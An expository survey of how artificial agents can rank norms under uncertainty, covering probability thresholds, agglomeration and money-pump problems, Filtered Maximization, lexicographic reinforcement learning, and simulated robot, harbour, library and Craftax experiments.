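In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith argues from what it means to rank one value above another. As in ranked expected value, each outcome has a pair of numbers, with a death as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1). On Smith's view, headaches matter only once the agent has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, and precautions can be appropriate without removing every risk.

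Suppose that driving to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and that the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 5 million. The agent leaves out the fatal accident, rescales the other probabilities and averages each of the score's two numbers separately. Driving then scores (0, 0), which is better than the (0, −1) for leaving the friend with a headache.

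Smith's argument, unlike Lee-Stronach's practical defence of a threshold, also applies to a planner with unlimited computing power, because even that planner could never give a headache any weight if it treated every drive as a matter of life and death. The argument does not specify the threshold, which Smith allows to vary with the context and the stakes.

Smith also keeps improbable outcomes in the agent's model and ignores them only when scoring an action, whereas Lee-Stronach leaves them out of the model. The difference matters when the agent learns something new. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and an action has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, so the agent ignores the third. If it then learns that the first will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 1%, which is above the threshold, but an agent that had deleted the third outcome from its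 model would keep ignoring it.

In Smith's theory, agents may ignore negligible risks but need not. With a threshold of 0.2%, the hospital robot may therefore take Route A. If it ignores nothing, its best option is to stay put, and Smith leaves open whether it may also choose that. Route C is not the best option in either case.

### Many small risks

With a threshold of 0.2%, the robot ignores the 0.1% chance of a serious injury on each trip along Route A. The chance of at least one injury is 0.1999% over two trips, which is below the threshold, but 0.2997% over three, which is above it. A robot that considers one trip at a time ignores the risk on every trip, even though the chance of at least one injury over a thousand trips is about 63%.

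This is the agglomeration problem. Smith and Jackson illustrated it by adding a second skier, who threatens another ten people, to their avalanche case. Each skier's probability of being innocent is just below the threshold, so shooting each one is permissible. But the probability that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

Tarsney replies that the threshold applies only to single choices, and that a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. This fits absolutist theories, which usually do not add up violations across choices. For example, they forbid a person to lie now even if doing so would prevent them from telling five equally bad lies later.

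The reply requires a way of counting choices. If the rifleman can hit both skiers with one bullet, Tarsney still counts two choices, because the rifleman could have shot either skier alone. If the only options are to hit both or neither, Tarsney counts one choice, and shooting is forbidden. Whether someone may shoot two people thus depends on whether they could have shot just one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

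Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people. Someone who does this a thousand times, with independent risks to different people, will kill ten people on average and has a 99.996% chance of killing at least one. Now suppose each of the thousand actions has its own button, and a master button presses them all. We could then remove the separate buttons, link the risks so that exactly ten people are certain to die, and finally tell the agent their names. If none of these changes matters, it is permissible to kill ten known people to save 10,000, and the prohibition on killing is not absolute. Tarsney thinks absolutists do best to object when the separate buttons are removed, because the alternatives seem worse.

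A hospital that buys a delivery robot is much like someone who has only the master button. The robot makes a thousand choices, each with a 0.1% risk, while the hospital makes one choice with a combined risk of 63%. If both use a threshold of 0.2%, the robot may make every trip, but the hospital may not buy the robot.

### One threshold for a whole lifetime

The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to the total risk from everything the robot will ever do. Suppose the robot has 1,000 errands left and may ignore injury only while the total chance of injury stays below 0.2%. It can then take Route C 20 times, for a total risk of 0.1998%. Taking Route A twice would also stay below the threshold but would save much less delay. The best plan is therefore to take Route C for 20 errands and stay put for the other 980.

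This robot at least chooses the right route, because any risk it takes on one errand now leaves less for later ones. But after 20 errands it is paralysed again. To let the robot take Route C on all 1,000 errands, the hospital would need a lifetime threshold above 9.5%, and few people would call a 9.5% chance of injuring someone negligible.

Tarsney objects that lifetime limits can permit one agent to take a risk and forbid another to take the same risk, merely because the second has used up more of its "moral risk budget". This objection is weaker for robots in one way, since a limit on a machine's total risk need not be fair to the machine. But the hospital could evade the limit by replacing the robot every 20 errands.

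To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the whole fleet, and perhaps every hospital. Lundgren and Stefánsson present the choice of scope as a dilemma. If each district of a large country applies the threshold to its own residents, every district is allowed to ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone in the country. If the threshold applies to the whole population over time, a regulator assessing one new chemical must also predict which other chemicals people will introduce later. Nobody can do that, and trying to would take more effort than an ordinary risk assessment, even though the rule's main attraction was that it saved effort.

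A hospital has an easier task than a national regulator because it can list its robots and estimate their errands for a year, so it could probably apply a yearly threshold well enough. But any total probability low enough to ignore would permit very few deliveries.

### Dividing up the outcomes

Even within a single choice, splitting a harm into enough variants can bring each one below the threshold. In Smith's example, a friend takes one pill at random from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers, and the threshold is 1 in 5 million. The outcome "the friend takes a poisoned pill" has a probability of 1 in a million, so it counts. But if taking each poisoned pill is treated as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and all ten are ignored.

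Grouping equally bad outcomes fails if the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on. The ten outcomes then differ in severity, and the agent would again ignore them all, so making the pills deadlier would make it permissible to hand one over. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible also fails, because each painkiller is then a separate outcome too, with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Every outcome falls below the threshold, which leaves none to average.

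The problem can also arise between different situations that are each described correctly. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes two commanders who want to test identical missiles under a 0.3% threshold for negligible probabilities. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If the first goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If the second does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 civilians inside, each with an overall probability of 0.2%. The threshold forbids the first test and permits the second.

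Lee-Stronach's version of the threshold compares each outcome with the most probable one, so at least one outcome always remains. However, the result can still change with how finely the outcomes are divided. In an example from Barrington, an act is safe with probability 0.998 and violates a duty with probability 0.002. The ratio is about 0.002, so with a threshold of 0.003 the agent ignores the violation. If the safe outcome is divided into two equally probable variants, the ratio doubles to about 0.004 and the agent must consider the violation. Distinguishing outcomes by a harmless detail, such as which of two doors the robot leaves by, could therefore change whether it may set out.

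A rule that ignores the worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability avoids this problem. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes a version, called tail discounting, that also ignores the best outcomes. But if the rule ignores the worst 0.2%, the robot still ignores the injury on Route A and takes that route.

Smith's own solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, rather than improbable ones. Suppose someone without protective equipment spends an hour in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second is about 0.02%. An agent that ignored probabilities below 0.2% would ignore the possibility of infection in each second. An agent following Smith's rule would not, because infection in a given second would need no special explanation.

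Smith proves that if one keeps dividing the outcomes, the scores eventually stop changing, but some tiny risks always count. If an agent picks a pill at random, drawing a poisoned one needs no special explanation, even if there is only one in a billion, so the agent cannot ignore that risk. Likewise, a robot whose accidents result from ordinary variation in braking distance could not ignore the risk of an injured foot on Route C, however small, and would stay put. If the accident could happen only through a wiring fault, the robot might ignore it and set off. Smith also concedes that a highly probable outcome could count as abnormal, which would allow an agent to ignore it.

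### Differences that no longer count

An agent that ignores a risk also ignores any opportunity to reduce it. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst ranking paints for a playground by their health risks. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability is below the threshold, the analyst ranks the paints equally, although the one with the chemical is never safer and is sometimes more harmful. An agent that reasons this way would also dismiss safety measures with little or no downside. On Route A, a robot with a 0.2% threshold would not slow down at the entrance, even if a one-second delay would halve the risk of injury.

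*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that consulting the ignored outcomes only to break ties fails in more complicated cases. With a 0.2% threshold, for instance, the robot that only damaged equipment scored 2.5, while the one that also injured people scored 0. Lower scores are better, so the more dangerous robot wins outright and the tie-breaker never applies.

Another possibility is to adjust the threshold for each choice. In one of Barrington's cases, a clinician can use an ordinary vaccine, with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient, or one that a chemical has made a hundred times more dangerous. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, the clinician ignores both risks and ranks the vaccines equally. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 50 million breaks the tie, and the clinician then prefers the ordinary vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the dangerous one. But if a third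 vaccine becomes available with a risk of 1 in a billion, the threshold must fall below 1 in 100 million to separate it from the ordinary vaccine. The ordinary vaccine's risk then counts, so adding the third vaccine makes the clinician prefer no vaccine to the ordinary one, reversing the earlier preference.

A threshold can also lead an agent to pay repeatedly for nothing. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) traces this to violations of the independence and continuity axioms. The earlier example of an errand that depends on a coin toss shows how.

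Suppose the robot starts with the safe plan. Before the toss it ignores the risk of injury, so it would accept a cost of 0.1 to switch to the risky plan. If the errand goes ahead, the risk doubles to 0.3%, which the robot no longer ignores, so it accepts another cost of 0.1 to switch back. It ends up with its original plan and a total switching cost of 0.2. If the errand is cancelled, the robot has incurred a cost of 0.1 with no benefit.

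Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), calls this kind of exploitation a difficult challenge and considers several responses, including resolute choice, which means keeping to the original plan. A resolute robot would avoid the second payment, but only by taking a 0.3% risk that it should now avoid under its own rule. Hospital robots are unlikely to meet traders who exploit them, so in practice the greater danger is that they will keep changing plans and turn around halfway. CVaR also violates independence, so avoiding thresholds does not remove every such problem.

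Defenders of thresholds tend to argue that they are useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond to Aven and Seif, who call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". No planner can consider every possible accident, and leaving out the least likely ones may be a reasonable way to save time. But saving time is a reason to ignore a risk only before anyone has calculated it, so it does not justify ignoring a known 0.1% chance of serious injury when a much safer route is available.

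*Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* extends the playground objection to Smith's version, because that version also ranks the two paints equally if the harm is abnormal enough to ignore. Smith has replied to this objection and two others, and suggests possible modifications of the theory.

### Limiting violations instead of ignoring them

Barrington rejects thresholds on outcomes and sets out five conditions that an absolutist decision rule should meet:

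- No benefit can justify a large enough risk of violating a duty.
- A sufficient benefit can justify a small enough risk.
- More severe violations count for more.
- More probable violations count for more.
- Higher-ranked duties take precedence over lower-ranked ones.

Infinite costs fail the second condition because they make any risk infinitely bad. Ranked expected value with a probability threshold fails the fourth because it treats all risks below the threshold alike. Capping the value of lesser goods fails the fifth. If the value of saving lives has a cap, someone who is saving 5 million people may prefer one extra dollar to saving one more person.

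Under Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, the agent first rules out every act whose expected violation is too high. It then chooses the remaining act with the best overall expected value, which still counts violations. If killing someone has a value of −10 million and the limit is −1,000, the agent may never take more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person. Below that limit, it still prefers a smaller risk to a larger one if everything else is equal.

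Engineers use two similar methods for ranked norms, which Tercan and Prabhu (2024) illustrate with a journey in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Thresholded ranking sets a fixed limit, such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes", and any plan that meets it is good enough. The other method sets a slack, a permitted loss compared with the best available plan, such as "At most 20% slower than the fastest I could".

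Thresholded ranking replaces a norm's expected violation cost *v* with max(*v*, τ), so all costs up to the limit τ count as equal. With a slack of δ, the agent keeps every plan whose expected cost is at most δ above the lowest available. In both cases, the agent then uses the next norm to choose among the remaining plans.

The lowest expected injury cost in the four-route example is 0, so a limit and a slack of the same size give the same result:

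| Limit or slack on expected injury cost | Filtered Maximization | Thresholded ranking or slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | D | D |
| 0.05 | C | C |
| 1 | B | B |
| 3 | B | A and B tie |

All these methods can prevent the paralysis while still counting the injury on Route A. They limit the expected cost of violations, so severity still matters. If running over a foot cost 100,000 instead of 100, Route C's expected injury cost would be 10, and every limit in the table would exclude the route. With a probability threshold of 0.05%, the agent would ignore the accident however severe it was.

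Slack and thresholded ranking let the agent use its whole allowance for a trivial gain. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors with expected injury costs of 0.001 and 0.049, and the second avoids a delay costing 0.01. With an allowance of 0.05, the corridors tie on injury, so the robot takes the second to avoid the delay. Under Filtered Maximization it takes the first, because the extra injury cost of 0.048 outweighs the delay.

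A fixed limit and a slack give different results when no plan is safe. During an evacuation, the safest route might have an expected injury cost of 0.20 and a much faster one 0.24. Both exceed a fixed limit of 0.05, so the robot must take the safer route, however slow it is. With a slack of 0.05, the routes count as equal because they differ by only 0.04, so the robot takes the faster one. Filtered Maximization rules out both routes, and Barrington leaves open what an agent should do when nothing passes the filter.

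The agglomeration problem returns in a milder form. A slack of 0.05 on each of 100 errands allows a total expected injury cost of 5. Keeping the total at 0.05 would limit each errand to a slack of 0.0005, but Route C needs 0.01, so the robot would stay put again. Unlike ignoring outcomes, though, a slack lets the designer calculate in advance the most that the robot will lose.

The same tension appears in planning algorithms that apply slack at every step. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Wray and co-authors proved that their method reaches the desired plan if the slacks are chosen suitably, but such slacks are generally too tight to leave room for the user's other preferences. Later researchers found that looser slacks can work well in practice, though without that guarantee.

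Thresholded ranking is also hard to learn by trial and error. The usual algorithm adapts Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state and assumes that the best action depends only on the current state. With a limit on total violations, the best action also depends on how much of that limit the agent has already used. Tercan and Prabhu show that the algorithm can fail even on a common type of task, in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and a lower priority is to take a good path there. Their alternative adjusts the whole plan in small steps. Each step improves the highest-ranked objective that has not yet met its limit, while trying to preserve performance on the objectives ranked above it.

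## Small planning models: what agents do under each rule

Researchers usually test these rules in a small simulated world with a few rooms or vehicles and a handful of actions. The simulation can show what an agent does under a rule, including results that are hard to predict from the rule's definition. It cannot show how often real agents would face the same choice, because the designers built the world to produce that choice. In *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, for example, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017) tried several probabilities for the boats in a simulated harbour and kept those that made the planning problem challenging.

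### A vacuum cleaner with four norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The robot looks after two rooms and shares them with one person, who changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each time step. In most of the tests, the person also makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each step. Vacuuming drains the robot's battery, so the robot has to dock from time to time.

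Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "until". The cleaning norm is **G** *roomsClean*, where **G** means "at every time step". Software converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and tracks the norm's status.

A formula of this kind is either true or false of a whole run. One dirty floor makes the cleaning norm false for good, and the robot would then have no reason to clean anything. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend any norm at any step, for a price equal to the norm's weight. The automaton then skips that step. The price falls by 1% with each step:

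violation cost = sum over all steps *t* of 0.99ᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected violation cost.

In the simplest test, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully obey because the person keeps making messes. If it vacuumed until its battery died, it would have to suspend the norm forever. So it cleans as long as it can, docks to recharge, and starts again.

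The second test adds the norm against damage, along with a puddle of water that would harm the robot. The puddle evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and vacuuming the puddle costs 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans that.

In the third test, there is broken glass on the floor. It injures the person each time they enter the room and damages the robot if the robot vacuums it. Ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot vacuums it despite the damage.

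The last test has the same glass, but the robot can now warn the person, who has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. Interrupting the call has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor and suspends the cleaning norm permanently, at a cost of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call rather than damaging itself.

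All of this behaviour is sensible, but the costs differ by a factor of about 67 in the puddle test and 25 in the glass test, so many other sets of weights would have led to the same choices. The tests also involve a fairly likely injury, so they don't show what the robot would do about a very unlikely one.

### How small a risk can decide the matter

Kasenberg and Scheutz do not work out the smallest risk that would make the robot damage itself, but it follows from their weights. Suppose the robot cannot warn anyone, and the glass injures someone with probability *q* at each step. Leaving it there for ever costs 100 for the dirty floor and 40,000*q* / (1 − 0.99) = 4,000,000*q* for the injuries:

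100 + 4,000,000*q* > 200 when *q* > 1/40,000

The robot would therefore accept guaranteed damage to itself to remove a hazard that injures someone about once in 40,000 steps. The same weights make it interrupt a phone call if waiting would add more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of injury, since 5 / 40,000 = 1 / 8,000. Large weights let small risks determine what the robot does, as they did for the hospital robot. With ranks instead of weights, the robot would damage itself however small *q* was. It acts instead of freezing because its norm also forbids it to *allow* injuries.

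The discount has as much influence as the weights. If suspensions were discounted by 0.1% per step instead of 1%, leaving the floor dirty forever would count as 1,000. In the phone test, the robot would then vacuum the glass and damage itself, even with the same norms and weights. Discounting also makes distant injuries count for little. At 1% per step, an injury certain to happen 528 steps from now counts as about 198, slightly less than damage to the robot today.

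Kasenberg and Scheutz call the validity of discounting future wrongs "debatable", but they also see problems with the alternatives. A planner with a fixed horizon is also short-sighted because it ignores everything after the horizon. A planner that minimises the long-run average cost per step gives temporary violations no weight, so one injury in an endless run would not count. They suggest that a hybrid may work better.

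Their method also becomes slower as the number of norms grows. At every step the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm, so each ordinary action becomes 16 combined actions with four norms and 1,024 with ten.

The 2019 version by Kasenberg and colleagues gives each norm a priority as well as a weight, but it can't show how ranks and large weights differ in handling remote risks. Its shopping robot acts in a world where every action has only one possible result, as does the agent in a follow-up paper, *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020). Each plan is therefore certain either to break the higher-priority norm or to keep it.

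Priorities help the shopping robot explain itself. When someone asks why it did not leave with everything, it answers that this would have meant taking the glasses without paying, which would have broken a more important rule. A robot that compares weighted probabilities would have to give a more complicated answer.

### Severity levels in a simulated harbour

Gasparini and colleagues reject a single scale of costs. They point out that criminal law sorts offences into categories and governments classify documents by level of secrecy. In their view, revealing one document at a higher level is worse than revealing any number at a lower level. A planner that adds up costs cannot follow this ranking.

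Their example is a harbour that a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat protect against unauthorised boats. The team has five norms:

- A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
- If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must.
- At least one agent must intercept any unauthorised boat that the team detects.
- If no agent intercepts it, someone must report it to headquarters.
- Drones should not reveal their location.

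The norms that begin with "if no" are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after another norm has been breached. In a simpler example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. In the harbour, the worst failure is neither intercepting nor reporting a boat, and revealing a drone's location is among the mildest.

A drone that has spotted a boat can intercept it, which is certain to reveal its location, or keep watching and rely on the helicopter to intercept. If the helicopter also keeps watching, there is some chance of a severe failure, in which nobody intercepts or reports the boat. If revealing the location has a cost of 1, the severe failure has a cost of 100, and no other costs count, the expected-cost rule tells the drone to intercept when the chance of severe failure is above 1%. With severity levels, it should intercept if there is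 any chance of severe failure.

The method first ranks every possible state of the harbour by how badly it violates the norms, with 1 for full compliance. A planner could simply add up the ranks along a run, but Gasparini and colleagues show why this fails with three short runs:

| Run | Ranks of its three states | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6, 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |

Run 1 has the lowest sum, although it is the only run that reaches level 6. The planner instead compares how many times each run visits the worst level, then the next worst, and so on. It prefers run 3, which has one state at level 4, to run 2, which has two, and ranks run 1 last.

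When outcomes are uncertain, the planner compares the *expected* number of visits to each level. This is the same rule as ranked expected value, and it is just as sensitive to remote risks. Gasparini and colleagues accept that an agent may therefore break a minor norm when no norms conflict, if this lowers the probability of a more severe violation later.

They tested two ways of finding a plan. One gives each level a very large but finite weight and adds the results. The other minimises visits to the worst level, then the next, without undoing earlier reductions. To save time, it stops at the first level where the expected number of visits stays above 0.001. The planner then deliberately ignores less severe violations, although this loss of influence for lower norms had looked like a defect of ranking.

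In three versions of the harbour, each run 20 times, very large weights and the level-by-level method produced plans of about the same quality, as one would expect in a single problem with fixed probabilities. However, the quality score depends almost entirely on the most severe level that the team reaches, so neglecting the minor norms would hardly change it. In the largest version, with three agents and three boats, planning took an average of 7,609 seconds with large weights and a standard method of choosing which situations to plan for. It took 3,236 seconds with the level-by-level method and a technique that concentrates on the most dangerous situations.

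The levels also make the timing of violations matter. When neither of two norms is more severe than the other, Gasparini and colleagues' planner prefers a run that breaks them one after the other to a run that breaks both at once, because a state that breaks both norms ranks worse than a state that breaks one. They say one might expect the two runs to be equally bad. Counting violations of each norm separately would remove the difference, but they do not see how such a count could treat breaking a contrary-to-duty norm as worse than breaking the original one.

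### Choosing what nobody could reproach

Another approach is to test whether the agent could defend its choice afterwards. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into an algorithm. The algorithm evaluates the decision from the end of each possible outcome, checking whether it was wrong given what the agent knew when it decided.

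Suppose someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they get nothing, but they can defend the choice because they had an even chance of something much better. If they take the apple, they can reproach themselves for passing up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the coin toss.

In the algorithm, an outcome of one plan is open to reproach if the answer to both of these questions is yes for some alternative plan:

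- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that a possible outcome of the alternative would not have violated?
- Was this plan also expected to do worse by that principle than the alternative?

A bad outcome due only to luck fails the second test. If every plan carries some risk of reproach, the agent chooses the one with the lowest probability of reproach.

The test case is a university library's automated system. A student asks for help the night before an exam, and the system could recommend a book that every other student on the course has borrowed. This would use the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 0.05 chance that they would find out. The student has a 0.54 chance of passing with the recommendation and a 0.3 chance without it. Kolker and colleagues ran the algorithm with five sets of values:

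| What matters | System's choice |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | Ignore the book |
| Avoiding discovery ranks above passing | Ignore the book |
| Passing is worth 1, misuse of data is forbidden | Ignore the book |

The choice changes between −1 and −5 because the expected value of recommending falls from 0.49 to 0.29, just below the 0.3 for ignoring the book. When avoiding discovery ranks first, the system would ignore the book even if the chance of discovery were one in a million. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that values of a higher class take priority "no matter how remote their probabilities".

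In the last case, both choices are open to reproach. Recommending the book always misuses data, so it is open to reproach with probability 1. Ignoring the book is open to reproach only if the student fails, which has probability 0.7. The system ignores the book because that choice has the lower probability of reproach.

The program also accepts rough estimates in words, such as "probable" for anything from 63% to 87%. The model by Engesser and Ciabattoni needs even less information. Its agent's beliefs specify only which situations are possible, not how likely they are. With no other information, the agent cannot average its violation costs, but it can compare the worst ones. It would choose a guaranteed cost of 1 over a possible cost of 2, because it cannot represent that the 2 is unlikely.

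### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues extended the procedure in 2025 to plans with many steps. In their main example, Hal urgently needs insulin. He can wait for a new supply or steal some from Carla's house. Each death has a value of −10, and stealing has these possible results:

| Result of stealing | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0.6 | 0 |
| One person dies | 0.3 | −10 |
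| Two people die | 0.1 | −20 |

The expected value of stealing is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Waiting is worse, so an agent that maximises expected value steals the insulin.

An absolute rule against theft gives the opposite answer and requires Hal to wait. Kolker and colleagues represent the rule as a yes-or-no verdict, under which a plan violates the rule if it has any chance above zero of breaking the law. A certain theft and a one-in-a-trillion chance of theft therefore get the same verdict. Waiting doesn't violate the rule because it involves no chance of theft.

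The planner can apply both theories at once. For each theory, it finds the probability that a plan ends in an outcome open to reproach, then adds the two probabilities to score the plan. Suppose Hal makes a single choice between stealing and waiting, and the designer ranks neither theory above the other. Stealing breaks the rule in every outcome, so its score is 1. Waiting is open to reproach only if Hal dies, so its score is the probability of his death. If he has any chance of surviving, waiting scores lower and the planner selects it.

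This verdict is harsh, particularly with the probabilities in the larger version that Kolker and colleagues used for their experiments. There, the new supply arrives in 200 minutes, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute interval without insulin. His chance of surviving all 20 intervals is 0.4²⁰, about one in 90 million. Yet in a simple choice between certain theft and waiting, the score would still favour waiting, because it rates a near-certain death as slightly less open to reproach than a certain theft.

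The designer can avoid this by ranking the theories. The planner ignores a reproach under a lower-ranked theory if a higher-ranked one favours the plan. If expected value ranks first, nobody can reproach Hal for the theft, so he steals. If the rule against theft ranks first, he waits.

### The four routes again

The hospital robot shows more clearly what the procedure does with rare and severe harms. Give it an absolute rule against injuring people and a theory that minimises the expected total cost, with equal rank. The probabilities of an outcome open to reproach are then:

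| Option | For causing an injury | For avoidable cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: entrance hall | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| B: waiting room | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| C: ward corridor | 0.0001 | 0.9001 | 0.9002 |
| D: stay put | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Staying put can always be criticized, because it always costs 5 and the robot could have chosen a route with a lower expected cost and probably incurred no cost. Route C can be criticized whenever someone has to step aside, because Route B has a lower expected cost and usually bothers nobody. The waiting room has the lowest expected cost, so choosing it can be criticized only if someone is bruised.

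The robot takes Route A, which has the most severe injury of the four. It would do so even if that injury had a cost of 3 billion instead of 3,000, because the score measures the probability that someone could reproach the robot, not how serious the reproach would be. Minimising this probability avoids adding up small harms until they equal a large one, but here it also treats minor and catastrophic injuries alike.

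The robot leaves its bay if the two theories have equal rank. If the rule against injury ranks first, the planner disregards every reproach for staying put, and the robot stays in its bay. But if the late sample might injure the patient, all four options break the rule and tie, so the robot chooses by expected cost and takes Route B.

As with a probability threshold, the result may depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. For an alternative plan, the formula counts every possible outcome that gives grounds for reproach. Splitting one such outcome into two with slightly different values raises the count without changing the risks. Counting this way does not change the choice among the four routes, but it could in a closer case.

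Kolker and colleagues also worry about agents that never stop doing good. A system that manages a company's investments might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. They therefore add a goal and a budget for practical costs such as time or money. The planner discards every plan whose expected cost exceeds the budget, keeps those of the rest with the lowest probability of reproach, and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost.

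This extended version assumes that any plan with no chance of reaching the goal costs more than the budget, so the agent cannot freeze by doing nothing. A designer could likewise require the hospital robot's plan to have a positive chance of delivery, but a plan that almost always leaves the robot in its bay could meet that requirement.

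## Training experiments: average compliance and the worst episodes

The vacuum cleaner and the harbour team started with a model that gave the probability of every outcome. Many agents have no such model and learn by trial and error. In this method, called reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The designer builds the norms into the reward, so choosing a risk criterion means choosing what the training will maximise. Because these agents learn from what happens to them, they may not learn to avoid a harm that hardly ever occurs in training.

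### Three rules in a survival game

Singh and colleagues trained agents in Craftax, a computer game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive. They added three rules, each forbidding something that can earn points:

- No Killing: do not kill cows, bats or snails. They are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability: take at most eight units of wood per episode. Each further unit is a violation.
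- Proportional Force: do not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

An episode is one game, which ends when the character dies or time runs out. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of training an agent to follow a rule:

- Fixed penalties: each violation costs 10 points. In some versions the game also ends, at either the first or the fourth violation.
- Weights: the agent maximises a weighted sum of game reward and penalties. The experiment tried five weights on the penalties, from 0.1 to 10.
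- A cap on the average: the number of violations per episode must average no more than a set figure. The training procedure raises the penalty while the average is above the cap and lowers it while the average is below.
- A budget within each episode: the agent gets credit for game reward only if it stays within a set number of violations in that episode.

With a budget of one violation, an episode with game reward *R* and *v* violations has the following score:

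score = *R* / (1 + e^(−12(1.5 − *v*))) − *v*

The first term is almost equal to *R* when *v* is 0 or 1, and almost zero when *v* is 2 or more. An episode with a game reward of 34 therefore scores 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. This is a smoothed form of thresholded ranking, applied to the violations that occur in an episode rather than to their expected number.

### Scoring each episode or scoring the average

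Suppose one agent commits one violation in every episode. Another commits ten violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both earn a game reward of 34 in every episode, and both average one violation per episode.

If the designer averages first and then applies the formula, both agents score 32.9. If the designer applies the formula to each episode and then averages, the first agent still scores 32.9, but the second scores 0.9 × 34 + 0.1 × (−10) = 29.6. With a plain weighted sum, the order makes no difference, so weights cannot distinguish the two agents. A cap on the average cannot distinguish them either.

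Singh and colleagues train the agent on the per-episode score by rewarding it at each step with the resulting change in that score. The agent also sees its running totals, because a first killing lowers its score by about 1 point and a second removes almost everything it has earned. An agent that minimises the CVaR of its total cost similarly needs to track its cost so far.

A graph of average reward against average violations cannot show whether this helps, because both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, not on how its violations are grouped into episodes. The weighted agents already seek the best trade-offs between these two averages, so the budget agent can match them on the graph but not beat them. As expected, Singh and colleagues found that all four methods lay on roughly the same curve. They write that if one method appeared to do better,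 it would suggest that the others had been badly tuned.

### The worst tenth of episodes

Singh and colleagues trained agents in 183 runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds (independent repetitions) per setting. They then tested every agent without penalties or early endings, for about 2,400 episodes per setting. They counted every creature's death because the game's own record includes only the first killing of each type per episode.

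An agent with no rule earned 37.1 points and killed a protected creature in 95% of episodes, so the temptation was real. The main comparison on No Killing is between three agents with similar rewards:

| Agent | Game reward | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
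| Average capped at 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last column is the CVaR at 10%. The budget agent kept to its limit in 99.6% of episodes and never killed three creatures. But it used its allowance to kill in more than half its episodes, slightly more often than the capped agent killed anything.

The weighted agent committed 3.0 violations per thousand steps, compared with 1.7 for the budget agent, so much of the gap between 2.20 and 1.04 may come from more killing overall rather than from how the killings are spread over episodes. Singh and colleagues regard the comparison as generous to the weighted agent, whose reward is a little higher, but an agent can earn that extra reward by killing more.

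The capped agent is a better comparison, because its rate was 1.6 per thousand steps and its reward was almost the same. The difference here is small, with about 10 episodes over the limit for the budget agent and 31 for the capped agent, out of roughly 2,400 each. The error ranges around the two tail averages, ±0.07 and ±0.03, just touch, though Singh and colleagues found the difference significant in their test.

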